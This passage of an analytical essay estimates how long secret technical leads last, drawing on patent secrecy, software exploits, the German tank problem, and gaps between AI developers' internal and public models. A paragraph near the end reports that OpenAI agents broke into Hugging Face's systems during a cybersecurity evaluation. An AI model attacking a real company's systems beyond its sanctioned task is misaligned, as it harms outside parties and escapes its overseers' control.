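A secret holder stays ahead partly because others cannot build on what it knows. Gross measured this by comparing patent applications from early and late in the war. An invention from 1940 could spend five years under a secrecy order, while one from early 1945 could spend less than a year. Among inventors outside the government's research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, after he allowed for the trend in similar open patents. He found no such effect for the government's own contractors, who could ask for permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

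The loss was mainly in patents that others filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. Others eventually took up the ideas, but later than they otherwise would have.

A second study covers peacetime, when secrecy orders are much rarer (Gross's figures for 2005 to 2015 work out at about one for every 5,000 applications). De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents from 1982 to 2000 that had once been secret. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older, public patents that the secret ones had built on. They compared 505 of these older patents with 1,244 similar ones whose successors had not been secret.

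While the orders lasted, the first group received about 40% fewer citations from new patents, and citations did not recover in the five years after the secret patents came out. Secrecy orders of less than a year made no difference, as we would expect if secrecy caused the shortfall, because the Patent Office at that time did not publish applications before granting them. The effect was clearest among inventors who lived far from the owner of the older patent, perhaps because those nearby picked up similar knowledge in other ways.

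The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, but this is a poor estimate of how long secret leads last. The sample contains only orders that the government had lifted, so it omits the longest ones. An order's length also reflects how long officials wanted secrecy, which may have little to do with how long outsiders needed to catch up. For example, Britain kept Colossus secret for 32 years, but its lead lasted about two.

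### How often outsiders find a hidden software flaw

Two studies of software flaws measured how often outsiders independently find the same thing, which neither patent study did. Someone who discovers a flaw that lets them into other people's computers has a small secret lead, which ends when somebody else finds the same flaw and reports it.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of flaws, from a private group whose name they withheld. The records ran from 2002 to 2016, and over those 14 years outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws.

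Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would have made the average life look too short, so Ablon and Bogart used methods from medical research that count a patient still alive at the end of a trial as having survived at least that long. For 127 exploits with suitable dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software made a statistically significant difference, though the sample was small.

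In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a much larger set of public records to count how often two separate parties had reported the same serious flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
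| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures for the two browsers because it wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated and some repeat reports from the same person.

The corrected figures are probably still too low. People stop reporting a flaw once the company has released a fix, so later rediscoveries do not appear in the records. Some records are also incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had been in the code for a little over two years, but OpenSSL credits only one of them. On the other hand, some duplicates were not fully independent, because researchers watch where others are finding flaws and look there too.

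Ablon and Bogart found that in a typical year outsiders discovered 5.76% of the private group's flaws. Herr and colleagues thought this was too low, but they measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw, including flaws that were easy to find. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found what a skilled group was hiding, which is closer to the problem of secret technical leads.

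Ablon and Bogart pointed out that a low rate of rediscovery may mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. If flaws are plentiful, a group can keep each of its own secret for years without being ahead of rivals who have found different flaws that work just as well.

### From a rate to a number of years

The simplest way to turn past cases into a range of years is to assume that outsiders are equally likely to find a secret in every year that it lasts. If the yearly rate is h, the probability that the secret is still safe after t years is e⁻ʰᵗ. The mean lead is 1/h. The median, which half of all leads exceed, is the time at which e⁻ʰᵗ equals one half, or about 0.69/h.

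Ablon and Bogart used this model to estimate their average, and it fits their data well. With a mean of 6.9 years, the model predicts that a quarter of exploits will last less than 2.0 years, half less than 4.8 years and three quarters less than 9.6 years. The observed figures were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years.

A mean of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find about 13% of the flaws each year, which seems inconsistent with the annual rate of 5.76% in the same study. At least part of the difference comes from which flaws the study counted. The lower figure also includes flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code and flaws whose status was uncertain, while the higher one covers only flaws that outsiders had found or could still find. Even with good records, the choice of which secrets to include can change the rate by a factor of two.

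The history of cryptography provides four intervals between a secret discovery and its rediscovery, counted here in calendar years.

| Secret | Holder knew | Outsiders knew | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |
| The principle of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| RSA or a close variant | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| The probable flaw in SHA-0 | 1995 | 1998 | 3 |

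Outsiders made four rediscoveries in a total of 29 years, so h is 4/29, or about 0.14. The mean lead is 7.25 years and the median is about 5. Under the model, about a quarter of leads would last less than two years and a quarter more than ten. About one in nine would last 16 years or more, as the lead in differential cryptanalysis did, but fewer than one in 50 would reach the 30 years that people sometimes attribute to the NSA.

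With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about 2 to 18 years even if they were a random sample. Two of the cases also come from the same small group at GCHQ, so the four are not fully independent. The rate for software exploits is almost the same, at 0.145, but this is probably a coincidence, since finding a programming mistake has little in common with inventing a new branch of cryptography.

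### Correcting for missing secrets

An outsider cannot know which secrets are missing from the four cases, but can work out how much different omissions would matter. To allow for a secret that nobody has found yet, the outsider can add the years it has lasted to the total without adding a rediscovery.

| Assumption | Rate h | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| The four known cases only | 0.14 | 5.0 years |
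| One more secret, still hidden after 25 years | 0.07 | 9.4 years |
| Three more leads of one year each, which nobody recorded | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
| One secret in five is never rediscovered | 0.14 for the others | 7.1 years |

A single hidden secret nearly doubles the median. In the last row, the mean is no longer useful because some leads never end. Ablon and Bogart faced a version of this problem and left out 13 "immortal" flaws, found in software its makers no longer maintained, because their method assumes that every flaw eventually dies.

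When a field is young, looking only at finished leads can make leads seem much shorter than they are. Suppose an agency makes many discoveries in one year, and outsiders will take 20 years on average to find each of them. After 20 years, outsiders will have found about 63% of the discoveries, and those will have taken 8.4 years on average. An estimate based only on these finished cases would be less than half the true average.

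The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. It implies that a secret that has already lasted ten years will, on average, last as long from now as a new one, but some secrets are easier to find than others. When more than one party reported the same flaw in Chrome or Android, the second report came within a month of the first over 60% of the time.

Suppose half of all secrets are easy, with a rate of 0.5 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05. The average rate starts at about 0.28. After five years, outsiders have found most of the easy ones, so about 90% of the remaining secrets are hard and the average rate has fallen to about 0.09. A secret that has already lasted a long time will therefore probably last longer than the simple model predicts.

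The rate also depends on how many outsiders are looking and what they have to build on. In the study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, secrecy reduced later inventions by 40%. If it reduced rediscovery by as much, leads would last about two thirds longer. If a field suddenly attracts many more researchers, a lead could close much faster than the field's history suggests. Five years is therefore only a starting point for secret ideas in cryptography, and a poor guide to aircraft or bombs, which outsiders have to build after they understand them.

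### Updating on a signal

The rate describes how long leads last when they exist. Likelihood ratios help to judge whether a particular lead exists, as in Turing's example of the man who died in bed. The calculation is easiest with odds. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an agency has a lead in some field, which is odds of 1 to 4. The outsider then learns that the agency has hired several specialists in that field, which would happen 60% of the time if the lead existed and 20% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

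A second signal with the same ratio would raise the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, but only if it were independent of the first. Suppose two newspapers report the hiring and both got the story from the same former employee. Once the first has printed it, the second will print it whether or not the lead exists. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 43%. Multiplying the two ratios would count the former employee's claim twice. The agreement between intelligence analysts and newspapers about the stealth fighter had the same weakness.

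Sources often overlap only partly. Suppose the second newspaper copies the first half the time and otherwise makes its own enquiries, with the same 60% and 20% chances of confirming the story. The second report then appears 80% of the time if the lead exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. That ratio of 1.33 raises the probability of a lead from 43% to 50%. An outsider who can't tell how much two reports overlap will get closer to the truth by counting firsthand witnesses than by counting articles.

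The same method works for estimating the size of a lead. With h at 0.14, a lead is about equally likely to fall into each of the four ranges below. Suppose open researchers now publish part of the secret idea. They are more likely to do this if they are close to the rest of it, and the third column gives invented figures for how much more likely.

| Length of the lead | Before the signal | Chance of the signal | After the signal |
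|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| 2 to 5 years | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| 5 to 10 years | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Over 10 years | 25% | 10% | 8% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total of all four products. The median falls from five years to a little over two. Learning of a large secret budget would not have changed the estimate, because such a budget is about equally likely in every row.

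To estimate the size of a lead, it can be more useful to watch open researchers than the secret holder. Den Boer's 1988 attack on the FEAL cipher contained some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had kept secret. Anyone who knew that secret could have seen from the attack that the lead was nearly over, regardless of what the NSA was spending that year.

An outsider also has to multiply the two results. If there is a 43% chance that a lead exists, and a 23% chance that it would last more than five years if it did, then the chance of a lead that long is about 10%. People who argue about whether a secret lead is two years or ten often forget that there may be no lead.

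### Counting tanks

Some secrets allow much better estimates than this. In the Second World War, the Allies needed to know how many tanks Germany was making. Analysts had prewar figures, agents' reports and prisoners' statements. In *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, Ruggles and Brodie (1947) recall that for any German factory they could find reports to support any level of output. The analysts could not tell which reports were true, so they used whatever seemed reasonable.

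In early 1943, Americans at the embassy in London began to study the markings on captured equipment instead. They started with about 2,000 tyres and then moved on to tanks. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year of manufacture. The codes were meant only to hide a tyre's age from customers, and some were easy to break. Dunlop's letters for the months spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards. From the dates and serial numbers, the analysts could work out how many tyres most of the large manufacturers had made each month, although they had seen only about 0.3% of those tyres.

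Statisticians later simplified the method into a textbook exercise, the German tank problem. In it, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the enemy captures k of them at random. If the highest captured number is m, the best estimate of the total is m(1 + 1/k) − 1 (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021, *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*).

Suppose the Allies capture five tanks and the highest serial number is 90. The 85 unseen numbers below 90 fall into five gaps, one before each captured tank, with an average size of 17. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) uses these gaps to explain the formula. The true total probably lies about one average gap above the highest number, so the estimate is 90 + 17 = 107. The sample also makes much larger totals unlikely. If there were 200 tanks, the chance of all five captured tanks being numbered 90 or below would be less than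 2%.

*A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) compares the Allied estimates of monthly production with German records that became available after the war.

| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times the true figures. Estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high for the first month and within 10% for the other two.

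The formula was hard to apply in practice. Ruggles and Brodie had about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents, but the Germans gave each manufacturer its own blocks of numbers and did not always use every number. A new model started at the next round hundred. Applying the formula directly would have meant counting unused numbers as tanks. Gearbox numbers were more useful because they ran without gaps.

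The sample could also be unrepresentative. Aircraft tyres made up almost 60% of the first collection but only 15% of production, because so many of the collected tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts had to treat aircraft tyres separately. Simon warns that the textbook solution ignores this kind of bias.

An outsider can rarely estimate know-how this way, because ideas don't come with serial numbers. A published cipher shows the minimum its designers must have known, just as a tank numbered 90 shows that the factory's numbering has reached at least 90. A few more captured tanks also give a likely upper limit on the total, but studying more ciphers by the same designers does not limit what else they might know. Even after analysing every entry in the DES tables, Biham and Shamir could not tell whether IBM had known of a stronger attack.

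## Measuring how far unreleased AI models run ahead of released ones

AI developers usually disclose their secret models within months, when they sell a version to the public and publish its benchmark scores. Outsiders can then compare the date a model was first widely used inside its developer with the date it was released to the public. The time between them is the model's *release lag*. Since November 2026, outsiders have also had a chart showing scores for several of Anthropic's internal models on the same scale as its public ones. This evidence is more like tank serial numbers than anything outsiders had for ciphers or aircraft.

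### What a developer can hold back

A better model is the most obvious thing a developer can hold back. It is also the easiest part of the lead to measure, because the same benchmarks can score internal and public models.

A developer may also have a lead in knowledge, in the form of methods that no finished model uses yet. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If researchers have found ways to make training three times as efficient since their company's last model, and the next model also gets twice the computing power, it will have six times as much "effective compute" behind it. Nobody can measure that gain with a benchmark until the new model exists. In the online commentary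 *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that improvements to pretraining, the long first stage of training, take three to six months to show up in scores.

The third advantage is computing power for running models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure was offhand, but a rough check is possible. According to dprkay, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of usage were each using about $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August 2026. A ten-thousandth of that is 75 cents, about the daily cost of a $20 monthly subscription. Wildeford's ratio is therefore reasonable if a heavy user inside OpenAI is compared with an ordinary subscriber, but much too high if the comparison is with a large firm that buys the same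 models in bulk.

Anthropic also runs its models on a large scale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Like the NSA's presumed ability to break Diffie-Hellman key exchanges that use common primes, this advantage comes mostly from money. A company that runs thousands of copies of a public model on one problem may get results that outsiders mistake for the work of a secret model.

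### Dated release lags

Only the Mythos and Fable row in this table fits the definition of a release lag. For the other models, the first date marks the end of training, a public feat or the start of outside testing, because nobody has published the date when most staff got access.

| Model | Earliest firm date inside the company | Public date | Lag | Evidence for the first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
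| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI's documentation |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Not planned for several months | Several months | The date of the contest |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable (Anthropic) | Late February 2026 | About June 2026 | 3 to 4 months | METR's chart of internal models |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 18 August 2026 at the latest | Evaluation published 1 September 2026 | At least 2 weeks | The testers' period of access |

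OpenAI waited until it released GPT-4 to disclose when the model had finished training. It had spent the months in between testing and adjusting the model, so its staff had started with a rougher version than the public received. On the day of the release, Microsoft revealed that its Bing chatbot, which it had begun opening to users five weeks earlier, was already running on GPT-4, so some of the public had used the model without knowing it.

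OpenAI's mathematics result is easier to date. On 19 July 2025, the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Contestants had first seen the problems on 15 and 16 July, so the model must have solved them within the previous four days. OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. The public release of that ability is harder to date, because a company can release it gradually, in products with other names. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore months ahead of what the public could use but had no clear lead over its closest competitor.

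The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos line. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to date an early version of Mythos Preview to late February 2026. The chart dates internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so smaller teams may have had this one sooner. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, outsiders knew that it existed and roughly what it could do, but most could not use it because Anthropic did not offer it to the general public.

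Fable, the line's general-use counterpart, became public about two months later. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it. Apolo mentions the order only briefly, but Brinton's calculation also allows for a period when Fable was unavailable. Because the withdrawal moved the public back to an older model, the gap grew without any progress inside Anthropic, which a release date alone would not show.

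When a developer publishes no internal dates, outsiders can still get a minimum lag from its safety testing. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and published its evaluation on 1 September, so the model was ready for outside testers by 18 August, ten business days earlier. The true lag was probably longer, because Anthropic also had to supply scores on 212 benchmarks and review METR's summary, and it would normally test a model itself before giving it to anyone else.

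### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The chart comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about half a person-year of work. The team held around 15 interviews and examined internal records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

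*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

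The chart uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay reads the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include. METR tried different assumptions, including some about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The results ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. After considering all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic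 was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks.

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide. The late 2026 figures are also less reliable than those for earlier years because the newest models score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

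Including the internal models raised the estimate only slightly. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at about 1.7. Someone who looked only at public models could attribute the rise to a single jump when Mythos appeared. But Mowshowitz argues that the internal data makes this explanation less plausible, because the later internal models continued along a steeper line.

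METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### What Anthropic redacted

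Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could say when it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

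Anthropic said the redactions protected information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic let METR publish scores for finished models but removed most of the evidence about methods that future models might use. Outsiders can therefore see part of the company's lead in models but almost none of its lead in knowledge. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the redactions are only weak evidence that the hidden knowledge is valuable, because a company would probably remove its research plans from a public document even if rivals had the same ideas.

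METR criticized the redactions even though it noted that doing so could make it lose future access to AI companies, which makes its account more credible. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed that developers publish how they allocate computing power, and promised to let several outside organizations examine such figures. These figures would help outsiders estimate the advantage of running models on a large scale, which METR's chart does not measure.

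METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain, so publishing that evidence would not have settled the matter.

METR also compared a public statement with its private version. In the public version of an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was technically consistent with these estimates, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks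 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Reading the gap from the chart

METR did not publish an average gap between internal and public models, but Brinton estimated one from its chart. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton compared the best internal score with the best public score, then averaged the differences. Internal models led by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for the days when Fable was unavailable.

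The starting date probably raises this average. Brinton began on the day most staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, which is when the gap opened. Starting a few months earlier might have given a smaller figure. The chart also has only a handful of internal models, so one unusually strong or late model can change the average noticeably.

dprkay noticed something else. Two of the internal models, which METR called "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", have the same dates as public models but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes each pair to be different checkpoints, or saved versions, of one pretrained model. If so, Anthropic's staff had a slightly better version of a model on the same day that the public got its own. The 5-point figure is the average distance between the best internal and best public models, so the two results are compatible.

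The table converts these gaps into time at Anthropic's recent rate of progress and at its earlier one.

| Gap in AECI points | At 29 points a year | At 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65, between checkpoints | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 5, average | 2.1 months | 4 months |
| 5.4, allowing for Fable's withdrawal | 2.2 months | 4.3 months |

The faster rate can be used to estimate roughly how long ago Anthropic's staff had a model as good as the best public one. The slower rate is better for estimating how long a rival would take to make the same gain if it improved only as fast as Anthropic used to.

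The two-month average is shorter than the three to four months between Mythos Preview's use inside Anthropic and Fable's release, because the average also covers days soon after a release, when the public had nearly caught up.

Anthropic's research teams probably have a lead of more than five points, because they may use a model before most employees can. The chart may also omit some internal models. But if Anthropic has tuned its newest models to its own benchmarks, their scores may exaggerate the lead.

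The estimated lag also depends on the choice of trend. dprkay redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. Unlike the single-jump explanation that Mowshowitz rejects, this fit includes some lasting acceleration. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview gave a multiplier of 1.69. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a multiplier of 1.63 implies about 24 points a year now, and 5 points would represent two and a half months of progress. Choosing between these trends therefore changes the estimated lag by only a couple of weeks.

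### Whether the gap will widen

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the capability gap will grow. His first reason is that when progress is faster, models improve more during a lag of the same length. A two-month lag equals 2.5 points when progress is 15 points a year and almost 5 when it is 29, and it would equal 7.5 at three times the old rate. The gap can therefore triple even if companies release their models as promptly as before.

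In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) also expects the lag to lengthen. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and a user interface, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and train the model for uses its own researchers may not need, such as making slides. This work takes people and computing power away from building the next model. Patel adds that releases could become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, and that companies may fear a strong government reaction. He also thinks releases will become less valuable to the leading company, because it could earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first.

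His argument depends partly on how much a private model helps its owner build the next one. Cotra estimated this from METR's doubling of the overall rate of progress. If better methods and more training compute had each contributed one unit of progress per year, doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute would require methods to contribute three units, so they would need to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

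Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so tripling their output takes more than three times as much labour. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally and output grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raised her estimate to about ten times as much because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work.

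The agreement between 10 and 12 only weakly supports the model. Staff voted with emoji, METR called the polls very loose evidence, and Cotra said a substantially higher or lower figure was plausible. People can also feel much faster while their experiments still wait for computing power. But if the real speedup is anywhere near tenfold, a company with a better private model extends its lead every week that rivals lack an equivalent.

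The main reason to doubt Patel's forecast is that a company that stopped releasing better models would risk losing customers, and with them the revenue that pays for the computing power to train its next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

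However, revenue only gives a company a reason to keep its public models competitive with those of its rivals. It does not limit how far its public models can fall behind its internal ones. A company that is well ahead can sell a model slightly better than its rivals' and keep a much better one for its own staff. If all the leading companies become more cautious together, they can all hold back their best models, because customers have no better alternative.

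The dated cases do not show that lags are getting longer. The lag was about seven months for GPT-4 and three to four months for Mythos and Fable, though the first is counted from the end of training and the second from wide use by staff. The gap in capability, however, may be growing. Models that do not reason step by step have improved by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If that rate also applied in 2022 and 2023, GPT-4's seven-month lag amounted to about 3.5 points, less than Anthropic's average gap in 2026. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's index and AECI use different sets of benchmarks.

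Anthropic has since given outsiders a way to test Patel's forecast. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. If Anthropic kept improving its internal models at 29 points a year during the pause, the gap would grow by about 2.4 points a month. In two months, it would grow by about as much as the average gap Brinton measured.

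New rules could slow that growth. Amodei has proposed making developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to have been public for at least 90 days before such use, and Brinton would allow developers to use only publicly released models for their own research. Under either of these stricter rules, a company could still keep a better model secret, but it could not use that model to extend its lead.

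## Reading public signals about undisclosed AI

METR's chart covers one company and ends in autumn 2026. To assess Anthropic's newest models, and everything inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a government laboratory, outsiders still depend on the kinds of signal that exposed Colossus and the stealth fighter. Some of those signals mean something different when the secret belongs to a company that has products to sell.

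### Why companies boast and agencies keep quiet

An intelligence agency has reason to hide its successes. If a foreign army learns that the NSA can read one of its ciphers, it will change the cipher. An AI company, by contrast, can gain customers, investors and recruits by announcing a success. Garland (2026) concludes in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that readers have good reason to ask for proof when a company makes such an announcement.

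Silence is stronger evidence when an organization would probably have announced a success. Suppose a company able to prove a famous conjecture would announce the proof within three months nine times out of ten. Three months of silence would then be a tenth as likely if the company had the ability as if it lacked it. That likelihood ratio of 0.1 is fairly strong evidence that the company lacks the ability. The NSA would have said nothing in either case, so its silence had a ratio of about one and was almost no evidence either way.

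The argument works only for achievements that a company can show without revealing its methods. Companies guard their training methods because rivals could copy them, much as intelligence agencies guard their code-breaking. Companies may also understate an ability that would bring new regulation or trigger their own safety commitments. A secret government project would have an intelligence agency's motives, even if it used a company's technology.

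### Proofs from unreleased models

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than one.

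A proof is unusually good evidence because experts can check it without trusting the company. Nine mathematicians checked OpenAI's proof, and *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version. The paper traces the proof's crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by human mathematicians. The model had therefore combined known ideas in a way that specialists had missed for decades. The proof sets a minimum for what OpenAI had in May but no maximum, just as the highest serial number on a captured tank sets only a minimum for the number of tanks built.

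It is harder to tell whether that minimum was above the level of released models. OpenAI wrote that the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. But the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, which gave it many chances to solve one. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one. A released model might have done the same if someone had run it often enough.

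A fair comparison would give released models the same problems, number of attempts and computing power. The models would also need to have finished training before May 2026 and to work without internet access, since otherwise they could look up the answer.

OpenAI's later results are harder to attribute to luck. On 1 August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), in which each result solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. In October it announced 372 more results from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them, which leaves little room for human guidance. To judge the gap from these results, an outsider would also need to know how many problems the model attempted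 and how many of the same problems a released model could solve.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach until near the end, so the proof shows the minimum that a mathematician and the model could do together. The model alone may have been less capable. Anthropic had this ability by 20 November at the latest, and probably sooner, because the work must have begun earlier.

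Companies choose which successes to publish, so accidents can give outsiders less selective evidence of what undisclosed AI can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, attributes the attack to unreleased models. Like the stealth fighter's crash in 1986, the attack was evidence that the secret holder had not selected to impress outsiders. It showed that the agents could attack a real company's systems, but released models might have managed it too if they had run in the same numbers with the same safeguards removed.

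### The Q* rumour

Leaks can reveal work that a company is not ready to demonstrate. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Reuters then reported that staff had written to the board about a discovery they thought could be dangerous. Some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough, because it could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak", which came close to confirming that the project existed.

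The reported ability seemed unremarkable because GPT-4, which was already public, could solve most school arithmetic problems. The important part was apparently the method, which trained a model to reason at length before answering. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September the company released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. The full version of o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad team, compared with 12% for the company's previous model.

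So the leak was right about the project's existence and field, and it came almost ten months before the release. OpenAI did not publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable one in January 2025, 14 months after the leak. If Q* already contained the main idea, OpenAI's knowledge lead over the open literature lasted at least 14 months. At the time of the leak, OpenAI may have had little or no working lead.

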